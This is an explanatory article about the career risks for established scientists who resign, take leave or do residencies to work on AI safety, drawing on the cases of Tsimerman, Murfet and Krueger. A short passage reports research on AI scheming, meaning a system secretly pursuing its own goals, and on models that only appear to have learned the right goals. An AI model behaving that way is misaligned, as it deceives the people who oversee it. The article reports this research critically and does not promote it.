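# Leaving an Established Research Field for AI Safety: Career Risk and the Chances of Return

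## What a mid-career scientist gives up, and what AI safety offers instead

AI safety is research aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It includes alignment, which means making these systems pursue what their makers and users intend. The field developed alongside machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, but it also attracts mathematicians, physicists, biologists and neuroscientists, including some with established careers. Some of these established scientists resign to join the field, while others take leave or keep their jobs and change what they work on.

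The best-known recent case of a scientist leaving an established field for AI safety is Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto who won the Fields Medal in July 2026. At the press conference after the award, he announced that he was moving to San Francisco to work on AI safety at OpenAI (Rieger, 2026, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*). A Fields medallist can expect universities to want him for the rest of his life, but most scientists who consider the same step have no such assurance.

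### How a research career is built

After a doctorate, a scientist usually spends several years as a postdoc, a temporary researcher in someone else's group, and then competes for a tenure-track job. This is a probationary faculty post, usually five to seven years long in North America, that ends in a permanent job (tenure) or dismissal. Most American universities model their rules on the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure* of the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). The statement limits probation to seven years and requires the university to decide at least twelve months before it ends. A scientist with the full seven years therefore learns the result by the end of year six, and if she is denied tenure, year seven is her last. Because the committee needs time to read her file, she has about five years to do the work that goes into it.

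The tenure clock includes full-time service at every university where a person has taught. The one exception is that someone who has served more than three years of probation and then moves to another university can agree in writing to a new probationary period there of up to four years, even if the total then exceeds seven.

Once a professor has tenure, the AAUP principles allow dismissal only for adequate cause or in a genuine financial emergency, and in most cases the professor must receive at least a year's salary from the date of notice. The AAUP is a professional association, so its principles are not law and bind a university only to the extent that it has written them into its contracts or faculty handbook. The principles also protect only against dismissal, so a professor who resigns gives up tenure.

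Tenure secures a professor's job but does not pay for research. A professor in the experimental sciences runs a lab, with its rooms, instruments, technicians, postdocs and doctoral students. The university typically provides start-up money for the first few years. After that the professor has to win grants, which commonly last three to five years and which most applicants fail to get. A lab depends on its grant pipeline, an overlapping sequence of current, pending and planned grants. Specialist reviewers look at what the applicant has published in their field and whether earlier projects worked, so a gap in the record leads to a gap in funding a year or two later. In the United States, the legal recipient of a federal research grant is normally the university, so a professor who leaves for a company cannot simply take the money along.

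Outsiders most easily overlook what a scientist's departure does to doctoral students. A student in a lab science usually works on the supervisor's project with the supervisor's equipment, often on a stipend from the supervisor's grant, and will need the supervisor's letter to get the next job. In biology or astrophysics, getting publishable results can take an entire six-year doctorate, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer. A student whose supervisor leaves in the third year may therefore have no finished work to show a new one. Because a busy lab has students at every stage, its head can rarely leave without stranding at least one of them.

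Many researchers, including nearly all postdocs, have neither tenure nor a lab. Their salaries are soft money, which means they come from grants and end when the grants do.

### Four kinds of destination

AI safety research increasingly happens at AI companies and nonprofits rather than universities, as Transformer describes. Governments now employ safety researchers too, and some people work independently on personal grants.

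AI companies pay salaries from investors' money and revenue. The job usually has no end date and no protection like tenure, so it lasts as long as the company wants the work done. The attraction is access to the most advanced models. Rieger cites a *Toronto Star* interview in which Tsimerman explained his move by saying that the best place for him to work on safety is directly within a machine learning lab. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel the same, although access varies within companies and some employees report having little more than academics do.

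A scientist may lose the right to publish at an AI company. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this review process affected which projects people were willing to start. This matters to someone who might want to return to a university, where a year of good but unpublished work looks much like a year of no work. Shorter stays are also possible. The *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a personal directory by cleverhack, lists a paid residency of six weeks to six months at the AI company Anthropic for established technical leaders.

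Nonprofit institutes also pay salaries, but out of donations. American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so most of these organisations depend on donors who worry about advanced AI. The largest of these donors is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups, universities and individuals working on the subject, according to Transformer. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. An employee may have an open-ended contract at an institute that has enough money for only eighteen months. The bankruptcy of one large donor, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, exposed this weakness in 2022.

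Two new nonprofits are aimed at academics. Tsimerman co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) in the San Francisco Bay Area and will be its scientific director. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes a place with seminars, working groups and guest lectures, much like a mathematics department but not backed by a university. MAISI's first full research semester begins in January 2027. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the former OpenAI safety researcher Adam Tauman Kalai founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They want mathematicians, economists and lawyers as well as computer scientists, and plan an active visitor programme. MAISI's staff will skip peer review when it slows them down, and RESI's founders value sharing over being first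 to publish. These policies suit people with established reputations. RESI's founders seem aware that they are harder on everyone else, since they promise to support the credit and careers of junior researchers.

Government institutes hire scientists as public servants. The main example is the UK's AI Security Institute, which advertised in 2026 for a computational biologist to assess what specialised biological AI models could enable. The advert, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, splits pay into a base salary and a technical allowance. The allowance is roughly two-fifths to half of the total, and the employer's pension contribution applies only to the base. Recruits must work at least nine days a fortnight, which leaves no room for running a university lab on the side. In an undated advert for a *Cyber Security researcher*, the institute asks for a commitment of at least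 24 months.

Some people can join the institute without leaving their old employer. *Research Scientist, AISI*, another of its adverts, allows civil servants to come on loan and staff of accredited public bodies to come on secondment. The parties agree in advance on the grade a civil servant will return to. A professor normally belongs to neither group, though the biology advert mentions secondments as a way in. The biology job requires knowledge of molecular or structural biology, protein science or a related area, so a biologist with machine-learning experience could take it and still use their existing expertise.

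Independent researchers live on a grant from a philanthropic fund. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* is open to people at any career stage, and its staff aim to review proposals within six weeks. Their examples of what they would pay for include:

- three months for a management consultant to explore options
- four months for a computational biologist to learn a neighbouring topic
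- six months for a recent physics PhD to study machine learning
- a one-year sabbatical for a professor in a technical field

Grantees must report any other income, and Coefficient Giving may then change the size or length of the grant. It may also turn down applicants who already have equivalent support. A professor therefore could not count on adding such a grant to a full university salary.

Other funds have worked on a similar scale. The ARM Fund, which supports work on AI risk, has made awards lasting five months part-time, six months and a year. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years a main source of small grants to individuals, made more than 820 grants to people and organisations from 2017 onwards. These totalled just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. Its managers have now closed it. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its lead manager lists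 grants to individuals among those that were legally complex for the charity housing the fund. EA Funds, the grantmaking body the fund belonged to, has opened a successor for early-stage projects, with about $1 million to start and grants typically below $150,000.

Most of these grants are far shorter than ordinary academic ones and work best as a bridge to a job. Bryce Cai, who had studied chemistry and mathematics, got three to six months of support from Coefficient Giving, used it to intern at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and now works there full-time. But funders choose which past recipients to display on their pages, and they leave out people whose grants ran out before they found a job.

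### What reversibility means

Reversibility is how much of their former position, funding, research standing and lab a scientist could recover after leaving, how difficult that would be, and how long it would take. The four are worth considering separately because scientists lose them at different speeds and regain them, if at all, in different ways.

Whether a professor can go back to the same post depends on the contract. A professor on approved leave usually has a return right, a written entitlement to resume the post, on terms that vary by university, but one who has resigned has to apply for jobs like anyone else.

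Existing grants expire or pass to a colleague while the scientist is away. To replace them, the scientist needs a competitive application with new results. Funding agencies set the deadlines and take months to decide.

Research standing is the regard of the specialists who review papers and grants and write letters for tenure cases. Nobody can revoke it, but it fades as the field moves on. It fades much faster in some subjects than in others, because a laboratory technique may be out of date in five years while a theorem stays proved. Even excellent work in AI safety may not maintain it. Many safety researchers publish first, or only, as preprints or as posts on the online forum LessWrong. Krueger asked people outside academia why they did not publish in the usual machine-learning venues, and one common answer, quoted in Transformer, was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked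 with them. A hiring committee in chemistry will not have read those forum posts and has no settled way of judging them.

The lab and its people are the hardest of the four to get back, and someone who returns after three years has to build a new lab. Students graduate, transfer or quit, the technician finds another job, and the university gives the rooms to a new hire. Cell cultures and animal colonies need care every week whether or not the professor is there.

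A scientist who gives up a post generally loses access to grants as well, because most public agencies fund researchers only through a host institution, and without grants the scientist cannot keep a lab. A right to return on an agreed date restores only the post, not the grants or the lab.

A scientist can easily keep some of the four and lose others. Early reports said Tsimerman was leaving his university, but by September Hemmadi (2026) was describing the move as a leave, and Be Giant still called him a professor at Toronto. He has kept his post, and his standing rests on a medal he will keep. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, gave up his post. He writes in *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, his profile on the site of the research training programme MATS, that he left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, an AI safety nonprofit. But his last academic subject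 was statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how systems learn from data, which is close enough to his new work for him to have kept some of his standing. Both men are mathematicians with no cell cultures to maintain, so their moves offer little evidence of what an experimental scientist would face.

### Three hypothetical researchers

The differences are easier to see in three invented people. The first is a tenured theoretical physicist. The second is an assistant professor of cell biology in year four of a seven-year clock, who runs a wet lab, one where people experiment on living cells and chemicals. The third is a neuroscience postdoc on soft money. This is what each of them has before any move:

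| | Tenured theorist | Assistant professor, year four, wet lab | Postdoc on soft money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | Permanent | Probationary, with a decision due by the end of year six | Ends in fourteen months, with the supervisor's grant |
| Funding | One modest grant, mainly for students and travel | Start-up money nearly spent, one large grant with two years left, one application pending | None in their own name |
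| Research standing | Twenty years of papers | Promising, but dependent on papers still in progress | A few good papers, enough to compete for a first faculty job |
| Lab and people | Two doctoral students, no equipment | Three doctoral students, a technician, instruments and cell lines | Nobody depends on them |

Suppose each of them spends two years on AI safety. The theorist would probably lose little if his university granted him leave, since he could meet his students by video and his older results would still be true when he returned. Nearly all of his risk comes from the possibility of resigning instead, because he would then give up the one thing on his list that he could not easily replace.

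Leave helps the assistant professor much less. Her university might stop the tenure clock, but her grant would keep running down, her students' years would keep passing, and the papers her tenure case depends on would stay unwritten unless someone else in the lab could finish them. Resigning would be worse in one respect, because if another university hired her later, her four years of service would count toward her probationary period there under the AAUP principles. Unless that university was more generous than the standard, she could expect at most four more years of probation, which would give her less time to build her second lab than she had for the first.

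The postdoc has the least to lose, because the job ends in fourteen months anyway and a move into AI safety may only exchange one temporarily funded position for another. For example, the Fields Institute's Centre for Mathematical AI in Toronto has advertised AI safety fellowships, conditional on programme funding, for people with doctorates in mathematics, physics, neuroscience and some other subjects. But the postdoc also has the least to come back to, because no university is holding a place open. After two years in AI safety, a return would depend almost entirely on research standing, which is weakest at this stage of a career, and the postdoc would be competing with people who had spent those years publishing in neuroscience.

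## The case for resigning and the case for staying in post

Scientists who want to work on AI safety get conflicting advice about whether to keep their university jobs. Some people in the field tell them to resign, because the work is urgent and nobody can do it properly alongside a professor's duties. Others tell them to stay, because a professorship is one of the best positions from which to do it. Most of this advice comes from machine-learning researchers who were choosing between a university and a company early in their careers, and parts of it suit a 45-year-old chemist or biologist poorly.

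### The argument for resigning

The argument begins with timelines, the field's term for forecasts of when AI will match or exceed human ability at most tasks. Many in the field call this level of ability artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Research can change how companies build and test such systems only if it arrives before the systems do. Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, described to Transformer how someone who expects AGI within two years might think: "We can't be standing around writing." Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI are like three years elsewhere. Training people takes longer still. A five-year doctorate begun in autumn 2027 will end in 2032.

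Professors also have little time to spare, because even with tenure they teach, sit on committees, apply for grants and supervise students. Someone who can find one day a week for AI safety needs five years to match the hours a full-time researcher works in one. A newcomer from another science will spend many of those days learning machine learning. If AGI is a few years away, this learning could take up all the time available.

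One complaint about universities is that they reward papers that specialists admire, whether or not the papers help anyone. A bioengineer who has advised at least ten people considering doctorates argues that many scientists compete to do the kind of work that leading journals publish, so somebody else would probably do it anyway. The bioengineer adds that those journals would accept only some useful projects, and that some projects are many times more useful than others, so a scientist who considers only the publishable ones may miss the few that matter most.

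To illustrate the third step, suppose a scientist can think of nine useful projects, leading journals would publish three of them, and the journals' taste has nothing to do with usefulness. The most useful project then has a one in three chance of being publishable in those journals. This hardly matters if all nine are about equally useful, but it matters a great deal if the best is ten times as useful as a typical one. Journals' taste surely has something to do with usefulness, so the real odds are better. Even so, the bioengineer gives the example of their own most successful paper, which made biotechnology more powerful in general but did almost nothing to make it safer. They are still unsure whether writing it was right.

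Krueger, who defends academic careers, thinks people exaggerate this problem. About a year into his first faculty job, he wrote that topics academics do not yet take seriously can enter academia if researchers treat them with enough technical rigour. He thought rigour also makes the work more valuable, because other machine-learning researchers can build on rigorous work and because progress is hard to judge without it. Another researcher agreed, adding that people often call a topic unpublishable when it only needs a clearer explanation and a better justification, but also thought computer science too dismissive of speculative work. Nobody can tell from the publication record how much is lost as a result, because ideas that nobody pursued do not appear in it.

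Academic incentives constrain people without tenure the most. The bioengineer estimates that an academic needs ten to fifteen years of doctorate, postdoc and junior faculty work before they can do much that is directly useful. A computer scientist replied with figures from several universities where 65% to 90% of candidates get tenure, and inferred that an assistant professor of computer science can risk spending some time on unfashionable topics, though not on something nobody in the department cares about. A tenured professor can go further. The incentives argument for resigning is therefore weakest for tenured professors, who would give up the most by leaving, although their students and grant applications still depend on publishable results.

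The last premise is that keeping the option to return divides a person's effort. To stay employable in the old field, a scientist has to keep publishing in it, and may also choose AI safety topics that former colleagues will recognise. The bioengineer sees some value in keeping an academic career possible, but would give it up for something better.

Short timelines, lack of time and bad incentives are all reasons to work on AI safety full-time, which a scientist on leave can also do. Of the arguments for resigning, only the time and effort needed to keep a way back favours it over taking leave. An assistant professor who has to keep a tenure case alive needs far more of both than a tenured theorist does.

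### Daniel Murfet's resignation

Daniel Murfet left a tenured professorship for Timaeus, according to the host of *Embryology of AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. For most of his career he had worked on subjects far from AI. His old University of Melbourne staff page, *Dr Daniel Murfet*, lists mathematical logic, algebraic geometry (the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations) and topological field theories, along with papers in pure mathematics journals.

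Murfet gives no reason for the move in his MATS profile, but in an interview while he was still at Melbourne, he described how his views had changed. A program's victory over a champion at the board game Go had already made him less attached to pure mathematics. Then, in 2019, he read a paper showing that AI systems improve predictably as they grow, and he began to think about changing his research. He described his belief in these results as that of an academic, "unconnected to practical actions beyond my research agenda". That changed when an essay from 2020 made him realise he had been thinking in academic timelines and budgets. Training a large model looks expensive to a professor but costs little compared with building a chemical plant.

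Almost every mathematician he knew thought the new AI methods were a fad, and he said that feeling so alone in his beliefs had kept him from seeing the risks. The argument about journals leaves out this disadvantage of staying, since colleagues can discourage someone from taking a danger seriously even if no papers are rejected. But he also changed his mind while at the university, partly because one of his students, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, prompted him to read the safety literature.

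Murfet's new subject was singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe invented. Training a neural network means adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, so that the network makes few errors. Two networks with different parameter settings can behave identically in every test but work differently inside, and so act differently in a new situation. Singular learning theory uses algebraic geometry to study the shape of the set of settings that produce few errors. Its supporters in AI safety hope it will help distinguish a model that has learned the right goals from one that only appears to have.

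Murfet did much of this work while he still held his professorship. In May 2024, Filan (2024) introduced him as a University of Melbourne researcher in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, and they discussed what the theory could do for alignment. Planning for Timaeus had started in June 2023, and according to *Announcing Timaeus*, its staff hoped to pilot a course at the university on mathematical methods in AI safety. Murfet therefore knew the organisation, its people and its research programme well when he resigned. Giving up the post was the last step in a move that began more than five years earlier, with the paper that first made him think of changing his research.

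The research has since progressed. The Timaeus team estimates a quantity called the local learning coefficient to help detect when a model's internal workings change during training. It has applied its methods to models with up to 7 billion parameters, well beyond toy examples. The host of The Cognitive Revolution still considered the work early, and hoped that more engineering and computing power would extend it to the largest models.

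Murfet has also kept in touch with academic mathematics. In November 2025 he helped run a programme at the University of Sydney for mathematicians who want to contribute to AI safety but do not know where to start. The schedule still lists his affiliation as the University of Melbourne, which may reflect an honorary link or an old label.

His case shows that a tenured scientist can resign and continue doing serious research, at least when the old subject is directly useful in the new work. He has not tried to return, so his case is no evidence of how hard returning would be. He also wasn't certain at the start that the work would succeed. When the interviewer asked whether deep mathematics could help with alignment, he said this was not yet obvious to him.

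### The argument for staying

David Krueger took the other side shortly after getting a tenure-track job at Cambridge. In *AI x-risk reduction* (2021), he explained why he preferred a university to a company for reducing existential risk (x-risk), the danger that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

Krueger's first reason is that academics train more researchers. He quickly estimates that an academic can produce about ten new researchers in five years, and someone in industry about three. He expects this difference to compound. If every new researcher trained others at the same rate, the second generation would number 100 for the academic and nine for the company researcher. But few doctoral graduates become professors. If only one of the academic's ten did, and trained ten more, the second generation would number ten, hardly more than the nine from industry. The compounding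 depends on how many students go on to supervise others, and Krueger gives no figure for that.

Murfet's time at Melbourne illustrates the training argument. In 2021, more than three years before Murfet resigned, Liam Carroll finished a master's thesis under him on how singular learning theory explains abrupt changes in neural networks. Carroll then lived on a research grant and is now an AI safety researcher at the Gradient Institute in a job that Timaeus helps to fund, according to Gradient Institute's *Liam Carroll*.

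Murfet and Krueger could both supervise this kind of work, but a cell biologist usually cannot, at least at first, and students who join her lab expect to learn cell biology. For scientists outside machine learning, the training argument holds only if they first change what their group works on, or if their existing subject is relevant to AI risk, as some biology is.

Professors influence people beyond those they supervise. Bau (2025), a computer scientist, writes that companies exist to provide customers with something of value, whereas the role of academia is to "create purpose in the minds of students and in ...". In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026), a forum post, an academic mathematician describes talking to colleagues and students about the danger from AI, and estimates that about twenty of them now put the chance of disaster above 5%. The writer thinks these conversations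 worked because the people involved already trusted each other. An outsider would have found it harder to persuade them.

The same mathematician reports that leading researchers are joining OpenAI without having spent five minutes thinking about existential risk. One reply to the post suggested that people who join a company without understanding the danger might make things worse, which complicates the case for resigning. The writer thinks it would be much easier to talk such people out of going than to recruit them to alignment research. Someone who has stayed in the department is well placed to dissuade them.

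Krueger's second reason is that a professor can speak more freely. He argues that a faculty post at a leading university has more status than a research job at a company, and that many academics suspect company employees of having sold out. He adds that companies do not support many forms of outspoken advocacy and are unlikely to back rules that threaten their main business. He thinks such radical measures are probably necessary. Later testimony about OpenAI partly supports his argument. A former researcher told Transformer that it was far easier for people there to make claims about how good AI was going to be than to discuss its downsides.

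Krueger also values choosing his own problems, partly for personal reasons. He had more ideas than he could pursue alone, disliked programming and did not want a boss, so he preferred managing others, writing and giving talks. A scientist who is happiest doing experiments alone would find that work less attractive.

Krueger also thinks tenure offers much better job security than a company can. A university salary does not depend on whether one philanthropist stays interested in AI safety, though the research may still need private money. Schmidt Sciences' *David Krueger*, for instance, lists him in the philanthropy's programme on trustworthy AI. He was still an assistant professor in September 2026, a rank people normally hold before tenure, so he probably did not yet have this security himself.

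### What Krueger's readers objected to

Krueger's readers questioned the importance of his figures on training more than the figures themselves. One argued that good research attracts people to a field by giving them more problems to work on, and that students can get general mentoring in any doctoral programme. The same reader expected to do better and faster research in industry, and thought that early research matters more than later research. Company salaries also leave more money to donate. But this reader found the argument about a public platform persuasive.

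Another reader argued that some safety ideas can be tested only on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and that universities struggle to afford the computing power. A professor in that area might achieve nothing important except by training students who then join companies. Krueger replied that academics could work with companies or lobby for public money, and that he expected more than most people did from experiments on small, simplified problems. The gap between universities and companies has since widened. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Transformer.

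One reader said that a tenure-track post at a top-20 university was much harder to get than a research post in industry. Another pointed out that someone who fails to get the academic job can still go to industry after losing perhaps two years. Both were discussing people who do not yet have a faculty post. A professor has already passed the hardest stage, and by resigning would give up the kind of post the first reader considered so hard to get.

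Krueger fully accepted one objection. He agreed that a researcher who could join the project that will build transformative AI would have more influence there than at a university, although it is hard to know in advance which project that will be. Jacob Tsimerman's move to OpenAI rests on a similar judgement about where safety work is best done.

He thought the decision depended mainly on timelines. He expected academia to start looking clearly better within five to ten years, so only someone very confident of short timelines should prefer industry. He confirmed to a reader that this meant ten to fifteen years for someone just starting a doctorate. He was also pessimistic about success if AI arrived very soon, so he thought it made sense to plan for having more time. A reader of his later post on the subject disagreed, arguing that far more people will have joined the effort by then, so one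 person's contribution could count for more now.

### What Krueger did next

Krueger's later career has only partly followed these arguments. In 2023 he joined the British government, on the founding team of what is now the AI Security Institute, and left after about six months. *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* (Mattila, 2026) reports his two main reasons for leaving. He thought the institute's technical research and safety testing were inadequate to the danger, and he could not keep speaking to the public while he worked there. In 2021 he had warned of a similar problem at companies, which restrict what their staff can say.

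David Krueger left Cambridge in 2024 and became an assistant professor at the University of Montreal. The following year he received a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research appointment under the country's national AI strategy. CIFAR's profile *David Krueger* describes his work as including outreach and advocacy as well as technical research, so CIFAR treats public campaigning as part of his job.

In 2025 Krueger also founded a nonprofit, Evitable. He wrote in *My new nonprofit Evitable is hiring* that its mission is to inform and organise the public and to end the race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. According to Manifund's *Evitable*, the nonprofit asked for donations to pay its first employees. Krueger has a university post to go back to, but people who leave other jobs to work for him depend on donors.

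The best-known advocate of staying in academia is on leave from Montreal for 2026 and is not taking new students, so he is not currently doing the training that was his first argument for staying. He has not moved to a company either, and is spending his time influencing the public, which he suggested in 2021 could matter more than doing research oneself.

His view of timelines has changed more. In 2021 he hoped that AGI was at least ten years away. He told Mattila that he now thinks superhuman AI will probably arrive within four years, and he argued on the podcast For Humanity that there are less than five years to change course. By his own earlier reasoning, shorter timelines should make academia less attractive, because new doctoral students would graduate too late. They do not weaken the case for a public platform in the same way, since a professor can start speaking at once.

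His title still helps him do so. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down, and two days later Krueger said publicly that the plan did not go far enough. *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) introduced him as an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and reported his demand for an immediate, indefinite halt to developing more powerful AI. Few companies would let an employee campaign to end their main business, but a nonprofit would, and Krueger runs one, so his independence no longer depends on the university alone. The professorship still gives him standing with journalists and a salary to return to.

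### Building a field outside the universities

If many scientists resign, AI safety moves further from universities. Transformer argues that this distance has already harmed the field, because ideas that circulate among friends and colleagues do not get enough scrutiny. Many of the field's researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, take money from the same few donors and know one another socially. Even when everyone acts in good faith, these ties can look like conflicts of interest.

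The article's most specific example is scheming, in which an AI system secretly works towards its own goals. A group of researchers compared studies of scheming with attempts some fifty years ago to teach apes language, when hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. They noted that most of the scheming papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already believed that very powerful AI could arrive soon. The critics take the risk of scheming seriously and want better evidence for it.

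A second example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand AI models by examining their internal workings. Academics who study language technology complain that newcomers to this area ignore established conferences and rediscover existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest misguided and attributes it partly to the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. In the week the article appeared, Google DeepMind announced it was pulling back from some of this work.

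Defenders of the separate institutions argue that researchers who wanted to work on alignment had to go outside academia. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as very fringe. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Defenders also argue that peer review in computer science is unreliable. Reviewers are unpaid, and so many now hand the job to ChatGPT that a leading conference has issued a statement condemning the practice. Online forums often provide quicker and more detailed comments.

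This reply explains why researchers left, but they still need outside criticism even if the review system is bad. The case against the separate institutions also has weaknesses. It rests on an analogy and on the complaints of particular academics, and does not compare how often safety papers and university papers turn out to be wrong. The article cites a survey in which most American adults trusted scientists to act in the public interest, but that result is about scientists in general and does not show that AI safety researchers lose trust by working outside universities.

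Universities are also becoming less hostile to safety research. Saphra calls it a "super, super hot topic" and says that academia has no shortage of students. The training programme MATS received about twenty times as many applications as three years earlier. This supports Krueger's case, because it suggests that the field has plenty of applicants and too few supervisors. But it also supports the case for resigning, since a scientist who leaves a university can now train people elsewhere.

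Experienced scientists could also reduce the insularity after resigning. Safety researchers gave Krueger other reasons for not publishing in the usual places, including that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers and that they were too busy. A professor who has published for twenty years can learn a new field's conventions fairly easily. She is also used to peer review and can keep submitting her work for it after she resigns. Whether she has time depends on her new employer.

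### The questions of fact

Some of this disagreement concerns values and temperament, such as how much a person minds having a boss. The rest depends on facts:

- Can a scientist on leave or in a joint appointment do AI safety work as well as one who has resigned, and will universities agree to such arrangements?
- How much research output does a scientist lose by moving to a distant subject, and does the loss shrink with time?
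- How often do AI safety grants, jobs and whole organisations disappear?
- How secure is the university post itself, given pressure on grants and the growing ability of AI to do research?
- How many scientists who leave a university manage to return, and what do they return to?
- What does a year or two of delay cost, compared with what a scientist can learn by trying the work first?

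## Sabbaticals, leave, joint appointments and short residencies

The third view is that a scientist should move into AI safety without giving up the university post. A professor can take a sabbatical or unpaid leave, divide her time between two employers, or spend a few weeks at a safety organisation and then return. People who favour these routes can accept most of the case for resigning, including the need for full-time work, and still think it better to ask the university for the time. If the work goes badly or the new employer closes, the professor still has a job. Some of the field's newest institutions, including MAISI and RESI, are counting on professors to choose one of these routes.

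### How the routes work

During a sabbatical, a university keeps paying a professor but releases her from teaching and committee work so that she can do research. In North America, professors can commonly apply for one after every six years of work, and choose between half a year on full salary and a full year on partial salary. The professor normally submits a research plan, and her department has to agree to the dates. Many universities also require her to come back for a minimum period, and may reclaim the salary if she doesn't. A sabbatical can pay for a first attempt at AI safety, but a professor who took one two years ago could have to wait four more years for the next.

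Unpaid leave depends less on years of service than a sabbatical does, because the university stops paying the professor and can spend the money on a temporary teacher. Universities commonly grant it for a year at a time and can refuse to renew it. The professor keeps her post but relies on the new employer for her salary, and sometimes for her pension and health insurance. Professors who take a full-time job at an AI company without resigning usually do so on unpaid leave.

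In a joint appointment, two employers share a person's time and each pays for its part. A secondment is simpler in principle, because the university remains the employer and the host organisation repays some or all of the salary.

A short residency may need no formal leave. Many North American universities let full-time professors do about one day a week of paid outside work. Over a forty-week academic year this adds up to forty days, more than the thirty working days in a six-week residency. But a professor who is teaching usually cannot take those days all at once, so a residency may be easy to arrange in the summer but impossible in February.

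A scientist can also begin working on AI safety without taking time away from their job. A mathematician who posts as Lionel started an online hub called Math for AI Safety to draw colleagues into the subject. It grew out of a survey paper and contains more than 100 pages of open problems in eight research agendas. The AI models Claude and GPT generated the problems, so a newcomer might want to ask an expert whether a problem matters for safety before spending months on it.

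### What a leave agreement has to settle

A professor on leave has the right to return only until a set date. If the new work is going well by then, she has to ask for an extension or choose between the two jobs. Universities tend to resist long absences because they can hire only temporary staff to replace someone who may come back. In most cases, leave postpones the decision about resigning by a year or two.

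Many universities limit what professors can earn elsewhere during a paid sabbatical. Suppose the tenured theorist described earlier normally earns $150,000 and takes a year's sabbatical on 80% pay, and his university lets outside money restore his usual salary but not exceed it. He could accept at most $30,000 from a safety organisation, even if it offered more. On unpaid leave, he could accept the full offer.

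The two employers may also claim the same results. Universities usually claim inventions that staff make as part of their jobs, and companies usually require employees to sign over what they produce, so a professor who works for both could end up promising one invention to each. She can avoid this by getting both to agree in writing, before she starts, which projects belong to whom. Full-time leave makes the division clearer, though she may still want to continue unfinished university work in the evenings.

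Someone must supervise her students while she is away. Video meetings may be enough for the theorist's two students, but a wet lab needs someone on site to approve experiments and take responsibility for safety. A colleague who agrees to do this will also have their own students. If the professor has gone to a company, she may be unable to tell her students what she is working on, so they cannot easily follow her into the new subject.

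In the United States, a university also needs the funding agency's approval before the lead researcher on a federal grant steps away from the project for more than three months. A full semester exceeds this limit, though a six-week residency does not. The agency may accept a colleague as a substitute, which is easier to arrange if the colleague already works on the project.

### Scientists without tenure

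Some universities stop an assistant professor's tenure clock during research leave, while others keep it running because the leave is supposed to produce research. The cell biologist in the earlier example is in year four, and her university must decide on her tenure by the end of year six. If she spends year five on AI safety with the clock running, she will come back only a few months before the committee needs her file, which will contain almost nothing in cell biology after year four.

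If the university stops the tenure clock, she gets that year back. But it will still ask outside specialists to assess her work, and some of them may notice a year without papers and overlook the letter explaining it. Before she leaves, she should get the university to confirm in writing how her leave will affect the clock.

She probably hasn't worked long enough to qualify for an ordinary sabbatical. Some universities give assistant professors a semester of research leave before the tenure decision, and she could spend it at a safety institute. But that semester is meant for finishing the papers the decision depends on, so she would lose her best chance to write them.

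A postdoc paid from a supervisor's grant usually has no comparable leave. The grant funds a particular project, so the supervisor can't normally let the postdoc spend six months on another subject. The postdoc can do a residency between contracts or ask for a few weeks of unpaid leave.

### Jacob Tsimerman's leave from Toronto

Jacob Tsimerman had almost every advantage someone taking leave could want. He entered the University of Toronto at 16, finished his degree in two years, and later became the youngest full professor ever appointed in its mathematics department, according to the University of Toronto's *‘Nobel Prize of mathematics’*. When he won the Fields Medal in July 2026, he had just spent a year as a visiting professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, so his colleagues in Toronto were used to his absence.

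He had also been moving towards AI for some time. According to Be Giant, he had watched its development with growing concern for a decade. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper classifying the ways AI could kill all or nearly all people. Cohen (2026), in *The Math Superstar Who’s Terrified of AI*, adds that he had shifted his focus away from number theory and complex algebraic geometry. He had stopped accepting graduate students who weren't engaging with AI, because he was unsure about the future of mathematics. One of his students was already at Anthropic. His choice of students reduced one of the usual difficulties of leaving, since the newer ones were less likely to need a supervisor who thought only about number theory.

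After the award ceremony, the four medallists described their plans. One was going to continue with partial differential equations, one wanted to experiment with AI, and one had no idea. Tsimerman said he would start a position at OpenAI.

He appears to have kept his university post, although early reports said that he was leaving. Cohen and the headline of the *Toronto Star* interview that Rieger cites both describe him as taking a leave. The podcast TOE introduced him as leaving academia temporarily when it interviewed him ten days after the medal, and in September Hemmadi (2026) still called the move a leave in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*.

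The terms of the leave are less clear. The university's announcement of the medal does not mention the leave, and Hemmadi does not give its length or pay. Someone hoping to copy the arrangement would need to know both, and whether Toronto has promised to renew it. A university might give its only Fields medallist terms that it would refuse other professors.

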